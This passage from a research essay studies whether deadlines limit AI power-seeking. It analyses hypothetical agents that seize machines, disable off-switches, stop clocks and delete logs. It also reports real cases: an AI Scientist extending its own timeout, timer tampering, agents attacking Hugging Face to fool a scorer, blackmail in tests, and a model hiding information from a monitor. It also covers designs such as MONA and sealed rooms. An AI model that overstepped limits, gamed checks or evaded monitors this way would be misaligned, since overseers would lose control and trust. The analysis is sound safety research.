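N cancels out, leaving the same test as for a single deadline. If controlling the suppliers would raise the yearly chance from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent would accept a risk of just under 1 percent, whether the goal covered one year or a thousand.

Repetition also gives the agent a new reason to prevent a shutdown. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance at the end of each year that the owners close the factory permanently. The agent could remove this risk by taking control now, but would lose everything if the attempt failed. The table shows the minimum chance of success the agent would need to make the attempt.

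| Years that count | Expected years of production without taking control | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | never worthwhile |
| 10 | 9.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 43 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The argument for yearly goals relies on the agent's concern for later production to restrain it. An agent that cares only about this year lacks that restraint, because it doesn't mind if the factory closes on New Year's Eve. But concern for later production also gives an agent more to gain from control. One that cares about the next thousand years would attempt a takeover even if it expected a 90% chance of failing.

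A yearly goal would be safer in this respect if the agent cared only about the current year and started afresh each January. The agent with the N-step horizon in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* works similarly, planning in a deliberately inaccurate world model that stops after N steps. Such an agent wouldn't seize a factory to gain production beyond its horizon, but the risk that a seizure might ruin that production wouldn't deter it either. People may also not want agents this short-sighted. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects demand for systems that can run companies and factories or manage scientific experiments, and these jobs require planning over years.

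### Records that someone can change later

A score can still change after the task ends. If the password agent's score depends on whether it had the password by Friday, nothing that happens on Saturday can change it. But if the score depends on a number in the operators' results file, someone could change that number on Saturday or ten years later. *Scheming AIs* describes a model whose goal is to make sure nobody ever edits a number in some database. Such a model would have an incentive to gain power and keep it indefinitely, even if it was only rewarded for short tasks in training.

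Even a small risk of editing matters over a long enough period. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone alters or deletes the file, it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. An agent that needed it to survive that long would still have to guard the file after finishing the search on Friday. It might also skip the search and write the number itself.

Carlsmith concludes that developers should be careful about training in which they edit the rewards for earlier episodes. This might teach a model to care about later edits, and so make the episode much longer than the developers intended.

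If operators plan to check the logs for seizures on Saturday and the agent is still running then, it could delete the logs before anyone reads them. In that case, the deadline that matters to the agent is the end of the inspection, not Friday evening. Switching the agent off on Friday would stop it from deleting the logs itself, but the agent could leave behind a program that deletes them.

An agent's incentives depend heavily on what its goal refers to. Carlsmith distinguishes between caring about a physical scoring process and caring about what some hypothetical process would conclude. As an example of the second, a model might want its actions in 2024 to be ones the 2023 scoring process would have approved, even though nobody will run that process again. A model that cares about a physical process has a clear reason to interfere with it, whereas a hypothetical process has no machinery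 to interfere with. Carlsmith calls the distinction hazy and still worries that a goal about a hypothetical verdict could lead to power-seeking for the usual reasons.

A trained agent's goal may also have no deadline, and training may favour such a goal. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wanted as many coins as possible over all time might earn more reward than one that cared only about the ten minutes, if its goal is simpler and so leaves it more capacity for finding coins.

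Carlsmith also describes a test in which, each day, an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. An agent whose deadline is the end of the day takes the 1. As he understands it, simple agents trained with a basic form of reinforcement learning learned to do this, but whether other agents would learn it too depends on how developers train them.

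### Stopping the clock

An agent can also gain time by changing how its time is measured. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* credits Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, with suggesting that an AI might find ways to stop and start its internal clock.

Whether this helps depends on which clock the goal refers to. If the deadline is 5 pm on Friday in the outside world, setting a computer's clock back doesn't give the agent more time unless it also fools the people who would have stopped the agent. If the deadline is when a particular computer's clock reaches 5 pm on Friday, stopping that clock postpones the deadline. For the password agent, stopping it for 55 days would turn five days into 60 and raise the chance of success from 22 to 95 percent. The agent would need twelve machines from the start to do as well in five days. If a failed attempt to control the clock meant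 losing the task, the agent would accept up to about a 77 percent risk of failure.

A one-day deadline was too short for the password agent to gain by gathering twelve machines first, but changing a clock might take only a minute. A short deadline can therefore rule out slower projects while also making control of the clock more valuable, since the agent will probably fail without that control.

Limits on how long the agent itself runs have a different weakness. Suppose an agent may run for one hour in total and has to find the password in that time. It could start a helper program on another machine, suspend itself, and wake up when the helper finishes. The helper could search for a month while the agent used only a few seconds of its hour.

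Tampering with a timer can also make work look faster without providing any extra time. If a test rewards speed, a false reading can earn the model credit for an improvement it never made. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a case of a model tampering with timing in its June 2025 report on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend. Cheating on a measurement in this way doesn't show that the model wanted a later deadline.

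### A timeout that went from two hours to four

A clearer example of an agent extending its own time limit comes from the AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research from start to finish. Researchers from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia developed it and reported the incident in 2024. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they gave the system two hours for each run of its experiments. When an experiment took too long, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another case, it edited a script so that the script would launch itself again. The developers described these as "sneaky ways to run code for longer".

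It is unclear whether the system broke any rule. As *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) explains, the system tests its ideas by modifying an experiment file that the user provides, and a coding assistant revises this file up to five times. The timeout that the system changed appears to have been in this file, alongside the code it was supposed to edit. The prompts in the released software don't mention the timeout. But in the released version, a separate program that the system can't edit enforces the time limit, so the incident probably involved an earlier version, whose exact instructions are uncertain. The system may also have written the script that launched itself because it misread the prompt, which said that a certain command would run after each change, as an instruction to arrange this itself.

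The system also made many ordinary mistakes. In the 2025 evaluation, coding errors stopped it from carrying out five of twelve ideas, and it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. In one experiment, it planned to try four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. A system this error-prone may have raised the limit simply in response to an error message about a timeout.

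The incident is therefore weak evidence that the AI Scientist was seeking resources, and it doesn't clearly count as seizure, which requires acting without permission. But it shows that a time limit isn't a hard deadline if the agent can rewrite it. The system didn't need to want power, or even understand why the limit was there, to treat it as an obstacle to finishing the experiment. An agent that planned ahead would have had good reason to try the same edit if a failed attempt carried no penalty.

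*CodeScientist* (2025) describes another automated research system that gives each run two hours. Its experiments run in a container, a closed-off software environment, which stops them if they exceed the limit but keeps the files saved so far. The instructions state the limit and suggest shrinking an experiment that hits it, for example by using half the data and noting the change. Because the agent has a permitted way to finish and its partial results are still useful, it has less to gain from extra time than an agent that gets nothing for finishing late.

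More recent agents have overrun limits without tampering with anything. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents given rules for how much time to spend exploring ideas acknowledged the rules early on and then ignored them. They also exceeded the limits on the length of their papers. The paper calls this instruction drift, and it looks more like forgetting than like a plan to gain time.

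In another of their experiments, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the opposite problem. It spent its $3,000 compute budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours of its allotted time unused. A later deadline would not have helped it without more money. A planner like the password agent would have noticed on the first day that money was the tighter limit and tried to get more, or at least spent what it had more slowly.

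### What the agent leaves behind

Suppose the deadline holds, and the password agent has its answer by Friday evening. It may still control forty machines that belong to other people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that agents with short-term goals are more likely than agents with long-term goals to give up power once they are done with it. This is an advantage, because operators who came to take the machines back on Saturday would probably meet little resistance. But the agent has no reason to return the machines on its own, or even to tell anyone that it has them.

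It also has a reason not to prepare for their return. If the agent has one machine and spends an hour of its five days writing a program to clean up afterwards, its chance of finding the password falls by about 0.16 percentage points. With forty machines, the chance falls by only about four in a million, but the agent gains nothing from writing the program, so it would still keep searching.

Some of what the agent leaves behind could be harder to deal with than the machines. If it disabled an off-switch on Tuesday to protect the search, the switch will still be disabled on Saturday. It may also have started helper programs and told them to find the password without giving them a date to stop, since adding one would have taken effort and gained the agent nothing. These helpers would keep running after the agent lost any reason to care about the search, and if they were capable enough, they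 might resist attempts to stop them.

In an extreme example, Arbital describes a broomstick that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron by 1 pm, and remarks that it could go on to destroy the world after 1 pm. The goal allows this but doesn't favour it, since destroying the world after 1 pm scores the same as standing in a corner. When two plans have the same score, the choice between them depends on something else, such as which plan the agent thinks of first or what habits it picked up in training. Destroying the world would take a lot of work for no gain, so indifference between the two plans is a poor reason, on its own, to expect it.

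Harm is much more likely when it is a side effect of something useful to the agent. Suppose the agent can run its machines slightly faster by turning off their cooling, which raises its chance of finding the password by one in a million but causes a fire on Saturday. The agent would turn off the cooling, because it wouldn't give up even that tiny gain to prevent the fire. It has no incentive to cause the fire, though, and a safe method that gave the same speed would work equally well for it.

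A deadline can therefore encourage an agent to put off costs until afterward. If the agent can rent a machine today and pay on Monday, after the deadline, the machine is free by the agent's own measure, even if the agent has no money and the owner will never get paid. An agent that needed to rent machines again next week would have to consider its credit.

The same indifference affects how the agent deals with other AIs. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith points out that a model that wants only reward within the episode would have a reason to expose other AIs planning a later takeover, if that earned it more reward. But it could also have a reason to help them. If another AI offered the password agent a second machine on Tuesday for leaving a security hole open on Saturday, the agent would accept, unless the operators had offered it something better before Friday.

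## Designs meant to weaken the incentive

### A sealed room

A deadline limits when an agent can benefit from resources. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that also limits where the agent can get them. The boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent is designed to maximize only its reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

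No information can leave the room while the door is closed, so the agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the agent has received all its rewards for the episode, so a data centre outside the room can't help it earn more, however long the episode lasts. The password agent, by contrast, could use new machines as soon as it had them.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn how its world works, and it might conclude that its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the evidence fits both beliefs equally well. An agent with the wrong belief might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. To prevent this, the design gives a lower starting probability to world models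 that need more memory during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events while the episode runs, so it should need more memory.

The safety theorem says that, as this memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only harmless models. In a harmless model, the agent's actions can't affect its current rewards by way of the outside world. The proof has two main assumptions:

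- The true description of the world is among the models the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't harmless needs more memory during an episode than the true one.

A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns. For this to hold, the mentor's true way of acting must also be among the possibilities the agent considers.

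The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The evidence for the second is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but they offer this only as a proof of concept. The theorem also covers only the long run. For the early period, they argue informally that the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

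The agent can still seek power inside the room, where the operator is its most useful resource. If the operator can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, both earn the same reward. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing in the outside world, but this is less reassuring if the agent can influence people without their noticing.

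The room also prevents agents from doing most of the work people want from them. The password agent, for example, couldn't log in to anything. It could only advise the operator on how to search, with no concern for what its advice caused after the episode.

### Approval for each step

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes the agent's training instead of its surroundings. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the reward that follows in the episode. It can therefore teach an agent to spend Monday on something that pays off only on Friday. MONA, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed, adjusts each action using only the reward for that step:

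reward for the step = immediate reward + approval.

For the approval, an overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance. *MONA* proves, in a simple causal model, that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all its later rewards, while this method gives it an incentive to control only the current reward and approval.

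If the password agent spends Monday breaking into forty machines, ordinary training gives the break-ins some of the credit for the password it finds on Friday. MONA rewards them only according to the overseer's judgement on Monday, so an overseer who recognises a break-in can withhold approval, and disguising it earns the agent no reward from Friday's success. But an overseer who reads "obtained more computing power" and approves will teach the agent to gather machines. The method discourages long plans that overseers don't understand or don't like, but not resource acquisition that they approve of.

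The researchers tested the method in three environments. In the main comparisons, they used the same rewards for both kinds of training and changed only the time horizon.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests that a trivial program could pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

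In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

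The third environment, Camera Dropbox, most resembles an acquisition phase. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so the agent benefits only later, when it pushes in the second box. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

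Achieving these results means giving up some performance. *MONA* illustrates this loss with a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer judging in advance would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained this way gives up good strategies that nobody can recognise along with the bad ones. In January 2025, the paper advised developers to monitor the systems of the time more closely and did not recommend using the method on them.

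The approval also must not depend on results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality came back. This is a serious practical problem for tasks with deadlines, because it is much easier to judge whether the password was found by Friday than whether Monday's work was sensible.

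*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, examines what happens when the approval is imperfect. The original experiment's published data show camera-blocking in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training and none under MONA with ideal approval. Heath replaced the ideal approval with a simple model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version produced no camera-blocking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. Heath's agents trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. The experiment shows that good approval is hard to replace. It doesn't show that imperfect approval is safe because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

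MONA is also weak against seizures that take only one step. In the programming test, a model could cheat in a single step by writing a program that listed the expected answers. The password agent could log in to a server with a stolen password in one action, and MONA would discourage this only if the overseer disapproved. The paper advises developers to keep each step small enough that overseers can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own.

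A model may also have learned bad behavior in earlier training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading language models exploited faulty rewards in simple safety tests without any training on those tests. It suggests that changing how training assigns credit may not be enough to fix such behavior. But in Camera Dropbox, MONA removed camera-blocking from an agent that had already learned it. MONA changes the reward as well as how training assigns credit.

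### Plans that are good enough

Satisficing means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Under Arbital's 95 percent rule, the broomstick has no reason to pour one more bucket once its plan passes the threshold, because no other plan counts as better.

Extreme plans also pass the threshold. Flooding the workshop is a reliable way to fill a cauldron, and Arbital notes that the rule permits it unless the designers add something else, such as a penalty for side effects. The rule would also permit the broomstick to build a second broomstick with no threshold and leave the job to it. Every part of the program needs a limit too, because a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible could go on improving itself forever, even if the cauldron met the broomstick's threshold.

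The threshold also has to be low enough for the honest search to meet. The password agent would need twelve machines to reach 95 percent in five days, so only plans that get more machines would meet a 95 percent threshold. The honest search would meet a 20 percent threshold, but the agent could still choose to seize forty machines.

Designers also have to decide what the agent does when no plan passes. Taking the best plan available, the natural choice, restores the full incentive just when the agent is in trouble. For example, the hourly worker that lost a unit to a disk fault had no plan with a 95 percent chance of success, and its best plan was the break-in.

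Capping the probability of success doesn't rule out a takeover, because an agent with too much control can easily add a chance of failure at the end. Suppose designers tell the broomstick to make success as likely as possible without going above 97 percent. It could carry out a takeover with a 98 percent chance of working, then fill the cauldron with a device that works 97 times in 98, making the overall chance exactly 97 percent. Choosing at random among all plans above a threshold would avoid this trick. However, the choice would then depend on how the designers listed the plans, and a long list may contain far more bizarre plans than sensible ones.

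Aspiration-based agents aim for a set average result instead of the highest possible one. Before acting, the agent works out the lowest and highest averages it could achieve from each situation. It then picks one action that would fall short of its target and one that would overshoot, and chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the target. After seeing the outcome, it moves its target to the same relative position between the new lowest and highest averages. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target was achievable, the average result provably equals that target.

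This guarantees the average but doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. With a target of 22 percent, the password agent could search honestly on its one machine. If it could safely seize forty machines, it could instead seize them with probability 0.22 and otherwise do nothing. Both plans meet the target, so the designers still need separate rules to exclude the second.

Moving the target helps somewhat when the agent falls behind, because a setback lowers what it aims for. But the new target depends on the best result still available, including through seizure. Suppose the hourly worker was aiming for 95 percent of its best possible chance when the disk fault struck. Its best chance is now 60 percent, which requires the break-in, so its target becomes 57 percent. Without the break-in it can reach only 51 percent, so it has to attempt the break-in two times in three. If it had been aiming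 for less than 85 percent of its best chance, it could have met the new target without breaking in.

### A price on resources

Penalizing the agent for the resources it uses gives it a reason to prefer modest plans. Suppose its score falls by 0.001 for each copy it runs. If copies fail 10 percent of the time, the third adds 0.009 to the chance of success, which outweighs the penalty. The fourth adds only 0.0009, so the agent stops at three. The penalty doesn't have to be very precise, since the agent would stop at six even if the penalty were a thousandth as large.

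Harder tasks need a much higher penalty per machine. At 0.001 per machine, the password agent with five days would want 22 machines. To keep it to one machine, the penalty has to be higher than the 0.172 that a second machine would add. It also has to be lower than the 0.221 that the first one adds, or the agent won't search at all. Operators would have to know a lot about the task to choose a penalty in that range.

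A price on machines also does more to limit how many an agent seizes than to stop it from seizing any. Suppose the agent can seize as many machines as it likes, and a failed attempt means losing the task but has no other penalty. At a price of 0.01 per machine, it would take only thirteen. But it would still try if its chance of success were above 25 percent, compared with 22 percent if machines were free.

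*MONA* contains a small example of a penalty that was too low to prevent cheating. Each step in Camera Dropbox reduced the agent's reward by 0.01, to encourage it to finish quickly. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, according to Heath, so the total penalty can't exceed 0.5. Since a second box earned the agent 1, blocking the camera was still worthwhile.

The penalty for using resources has to cover everything the agent uses, including what its helpers take. Suppose the agent loses 0.001 for each program it starts, and nothing for what those programs do. It can start one helper and have it seize forty machines. If the seizure is safe, the agent's chance of success rises from 22 percent to more than 99.99 percent, for a penalty of only 0.001.

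Penalizing an agent for the machines it uses but not for the control it takes leaves a similar gap. For a given number of copies, the penalty is the same whether or not the agent disables the off-switch, so it has no effect on that choice. If the penalty for a fourth copy is too high, disabling the off-switch may become the least penalized way for the agent to improve its chances.

Charging an agent for its machines only until Friday doesn't give it a reason to switch them off for Saturday. Operators also can't charge for machines they don't know about, so charging for recorded use makes hidden machines more attractive to the agent than ones it asked for.

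An agent could also combine a penalty on resource use with satisficing by choosing the plan with the lowest penalty among those that pass the threshold. With a threshold of 20 percent, the password agent would then search on its one machine. This works well as long as the threshold is achievable and the penalty covers every resource a plan uses. If a helper's machines carry no penalty, the agent may again choose to start a helper.

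### Pay for part of the job

A success-by-deadline goal encourages late gambles because almost finishing earns nothing. Partial credit changes this by rewarding incomplete work. The hourly worker that needed 4 units in three hours could not succeed with the safe method. If it receives a quarter of full credit for each unit, up to four, the safe method earns 0.75. Working safely for an hour and then gambling until it succeeds, which used to give the best chance of success without a break-in, now earns about 0.63 on average, and the break-in earns 0.6. The agent therefore works safely and delivers 3 units.

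This depends on whether the agent keeps its reward for earlier units when it gets caught. Suppose the break-in has a 70 percent chance of working. An agent that tries it immediately earns 0.7 on average, less than it would by working safely. But it could produce one unit first and then break in, which would still leave an hour to make the other three. If it keeps the reward for the first unit when the break-in fails, this plan earns an average of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.775, which is more than it would earn by working safely. To prevent this, operators would have to cancel the reward for earlier units whenever they caught the agent seizing something.

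Partial credit does much less to discourage early acquisition. Suppose operators reward the password agent for every password it tries, whether or not it finds the right one. The agent would still maximize machine-days, so if gathering is safe, it would gather for just as long. Capping the reward solves this. If the agent earns the full reward for trying as many passwords as one machine can try in ten days, one machine is enough, and extra machines are useful only in case that one breaks down.

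Some jobs can't be divided in this way. Three quarters of a mathematical proof may be worth nothing to the person who requested it, and an agent that receives full reward for trying passwords has no incentive to find the right one.

Giving an agent credit for intermediate steps may not improve those steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes some of the misbehaviour of AI agents to rewarding only the final result, which leaves everything before it unconstrained. But credit for the number of units produced doesn't constrain how the agent produces them. The programming test in *MONA* gave separate credit for writing tests, and under ordinary training the agent used that step to make the next one easier. Operators who reward intermediate work have to check its quality as well as its quantity, and the agent has more things to fake.

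### Shorter jobs

Since a one-day deadline is shorter than the password agent's payback time, operators could split a ten-day search into ten one-day jobs. An agent that cares only about the current job would search all day, every day. Over ten days, it would have a 39 percent chance of finding the password, the same as an agent that searched honestly for ten days straight. In this example, the only loss from splitting the job is what the agent would have gained from the extra machines.

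This works only if the agent doesn't care about later jobs. Suppose it has ten daily jobs, each to find a new password, and it values them equally and keeps its machines overnight. Each day it can either search or double its machines. If it doubles on the first day, it gives up about 0.05 of a success, but the second machine adds about 0.42 over the next nine days. Its best plan is to double for five days, during which its operators would see it fail every job, and then search with 32 machines for the other five. It then completes about four of the ten jobs on average, compared with about half of one if it never doubles.

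Resources can also build up without anyone planning it. If machines can keep searching while their number doubles, gathering more of them helps even on a one-day job. Each agent gathers machines for its own benefit and cares about nothing beyond the end of the day, but if nobody takes the machines back at night, the next agent starts with twice as many as the last one did. After ten days there are 1,024 machines.

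Access and knowledge can carry over too. An agent that must first spend a day opening accounts won't gather resources on a three-day job. If the accounts are still open from an earlier job, the same agent should gather for about a day and a half. Operators would therefore have to take back machines, close accounts, change passwords and delete helper programs between jobs. A full reset is difficult when the next job needs the notes from the last one. Even the boxed myopic agent's room can change between episodes because the operator comes and goes, but the agent has no reason to prepare the room for a later episode.

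Splitting the work by time can also make an agent more reckless. The password agent accepts much worse odds on an instant seizure when it has one day than when it has five. Operators could avoid this by dividing the work into jobs that are likely to succeed. An agent told to find the password by tonight will probably fail, but one told to try the next million passwords by tonight may be nearly certain to succeed on one machine, so it would have almost nothing to gain from a risky seizure.

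*MONA* describes a way to train agents on long tasks while limiting how far ahead they plan. Training counts rewards only for a fixed number of steps ahead, and an overseer's approval accounts for everything after that. In the Camera Dropbox environment, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made camera-blocking more likely. When the approval was unreliable, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, though some settings still gave good results without camera-blocking. Developers would need to keep the number of steps below the time it takes for acquiring resources to produce a net benefit. They may not know that time, and it gets shorter as agents become better at acquiring resources.

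The table shows how each design affects four parts of the incentive.

| Design | Redundancy | Early acquisition | Late gambles | Effects after the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed room with short episodes | No reason for copies outside the room | No reason to acquire anything outside the room | Can still try to deceive or threaten the operator | No reason to cause harm or prevent it |
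| Approval for each step | Depends on what the overseer approves | Discourages long plans that the overseer wouldn't approve | Discourages them if the overseer recognises and rejects them | Counts them if the overseer foresees them |
| Satisficing | No need for more once a plan passes the threshold | Not needed if honest work passes, but still allowed | Returns if no plan passes and the agent takes the best one | Ignores them |
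| Price on resources | Limits the number of copies | Limits the amount taken | Has little effect on hard tasks unless the price is high | Counts only what the price covers |
| Partial credit | Has little effect unless the pay has a limit | Has little effect unless honest work can earn full pay | Removes them when honest work earns more on average | Ignores them |
| Short jobs | Can increase the need for parallel copies | Removes it if the job is shorter than the payback time and nothing carries over | Can make instant seizure more tempting if the job is likely to fail | Ignores them unless operators reset everything between jobs |

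## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

The password agent always knows how much time it has left and plans around it. Agents built on language models often do neither, so a deadline may affect them quite differently. The closest tests of real agents either change other conditions along with the deadline or measure something other than resource acquisition.

### Keeping track of time

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) varied the time limit directly, in negotiations between language-model agents. It compared three ways of telling them about the limit, with 100 negotiations for each combination of method and limit:

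- The researchers stated the limit once.
- The agents saw a numerical countdown at every turn.
- The agents saw a reminder at every turn to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching, but no number.

Agents told the time limit only once did not reliably adapt as time ran out. A vague reminder led to more agreements than a countdown, both overall and under a six-minute limit. The agents had little trouble agreeing when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so they could bargain well enough but lost track of time.

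An agent that loses track of time can't tell whether seizing a server will be worthwhile before a Friday deadline. If it seizes no resources during a short job, it may not have considered the time. The urgently worded reminder gave the agents less information than the countdown but had more effect, which suggests that they were responding partly to its wording.

*AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep making mistakes about time even when they can see timestamps. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research tasks, a time budget had little influence on what the agents did. The paper attributes this to the lack of direct feedback rewarding efficiency. One agent started a job on one of a computer's graphics processors and, 55 steps later, started another job that needed all of them. An agent that forgets which machines it is using is unlikely to plan carefully how to acquire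 resources.

A deadline can still determine which uses of time are worthwhile, whether or not the agent plans around it. *Late but Valuable* (2026) examined 1,200 answers from a model that could think before answering. Answers that used more than 400 thinking tokens (pieces of text generated before answering) brought a gain of 0.526, compared with 0.049 for those that used none. But with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, none of the answers with more than 400 thinking tokens arrived in time, while 97 percent of those without any did.

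### A benchmark that includes time pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes language models use tools they have been warned against. It has 979 scenarios, each run with six kinds of pressure, including time pressure. In every scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that are supposed to complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do.

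Each time the agent calls the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that put increasing pressure on it, with up to twelve turns to respond to each. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

The table shows how often some of the twelve models used the forbidden tool, first with no pressure and then with time pressure.

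| Model | No pressure | Time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.4% |

All of these models are now old, and the differences between them are large. Time pressure was not unusually effective compared with the other five kinds of pressure, such as financial pressure and the threat of replacement, whose averages ranged from 42.8 to 49.0 percent.

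The deadline varied from more than six months away to less than an hour. Messages with closer deadlines also contained threats of greater losses, more urgent demands, offers of more resources and descriptions of closer monitoring. The senders changed too, from automated systems at the longest deadlines to senior executives at the shortest. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of a shorter deadline.

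The runs with pressure also gave the agents more chances to misbehave. A run counts as misuse if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, and a full run with pressure has thirteen stages, while the test without pressure has one. An agent with a constant 5 percent chance of using the tool at each stage would score 5 percent without pressure and 49 percent with it, even if it ignored every message. The extra chances can't be the whole explanation, because more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a pressure message.

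The benchmark can't test the payback account either, because the safe tool always fails and the forbidden one works at once. An agent that cared only about finishing in time would use the forbidden tool whether it had six months or an hour. On average, the models refused to use it in more than half of the runs, so they usually weren't pursuing the task this single-mindedly. Only 63 of the 979 scenarios were specifically about acquiring resources: 35 concerned computing resources and access, and 28 concerned chemicals and equipment.

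### Running a business to a final date

A simulated business that has to earn as much as possible by a fixed date seems a better place to look for an acquisition phase. Like the insect colony, the business should invest early and switch to collecting profit before the deadline.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine over a long period. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, warned executives of imminent business failure and announced that the business was closing. Later it complained about fees charged after the closure. This happened in the first third of the run, and the model seems to have been confused about the state of its business. Although the behavior resembles desperation before a deadline, the end of the simulation had no obvious effect on it.

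*AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of machines to manage. Agents must pay for a visit to move stock from the warehouse to a machine before it can earn anything. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based method of managing stock. Agents that struggle with a routine investment like restocking may also fail to gather resources when a payback calculation would justify it. Neither benchmark's results show how agents behave as the final date approaches or compare a short period with a long one.

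### Tests with other kinds of pressure

Several tests of harmful behaviour vary the agent's circumstances without varying its deadline. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models could send emails and read sensitive information at a fictional company. When their goals conflicted with the company's, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. The survey also describes a study by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty researchers worked with agents for two weeks and saw some agents use resources without any control. Those agents may have been acquiring resources, or someone may have forgotten to stop a program.

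*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies five conditions, but none of them is a deadline. One condition is whether the system blocks a forbidden action outright or only resists it. Varying this is close to varying the chance that an attempt to seize resources succeeds, so a similar design could test whether agents take more risks when they have less to lose.

### The Hugging Face incident

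In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

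METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks, as the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be beaten in the intended way. The agents had found another way to produce the required answers but believed that the scorer would check their method and fail them. OpenAI hadn't actually included that check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

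In the test for seizure, an agent that thinks it has no chance of succeeding honestly will accept almost any risk. These agents had reason to think this from the start, without first falling behind schedule. METR's account of how the benchmark contributed to the attack lists the impossible tasks, the number of agents running at once and the large budgets that let some of them run for many days, but not a shortage of time. The long runs may have contributed to the attack by giving the agents time for ambitious projects, but OpenAI wasn't testing this by comparing long and short runs of the same task.

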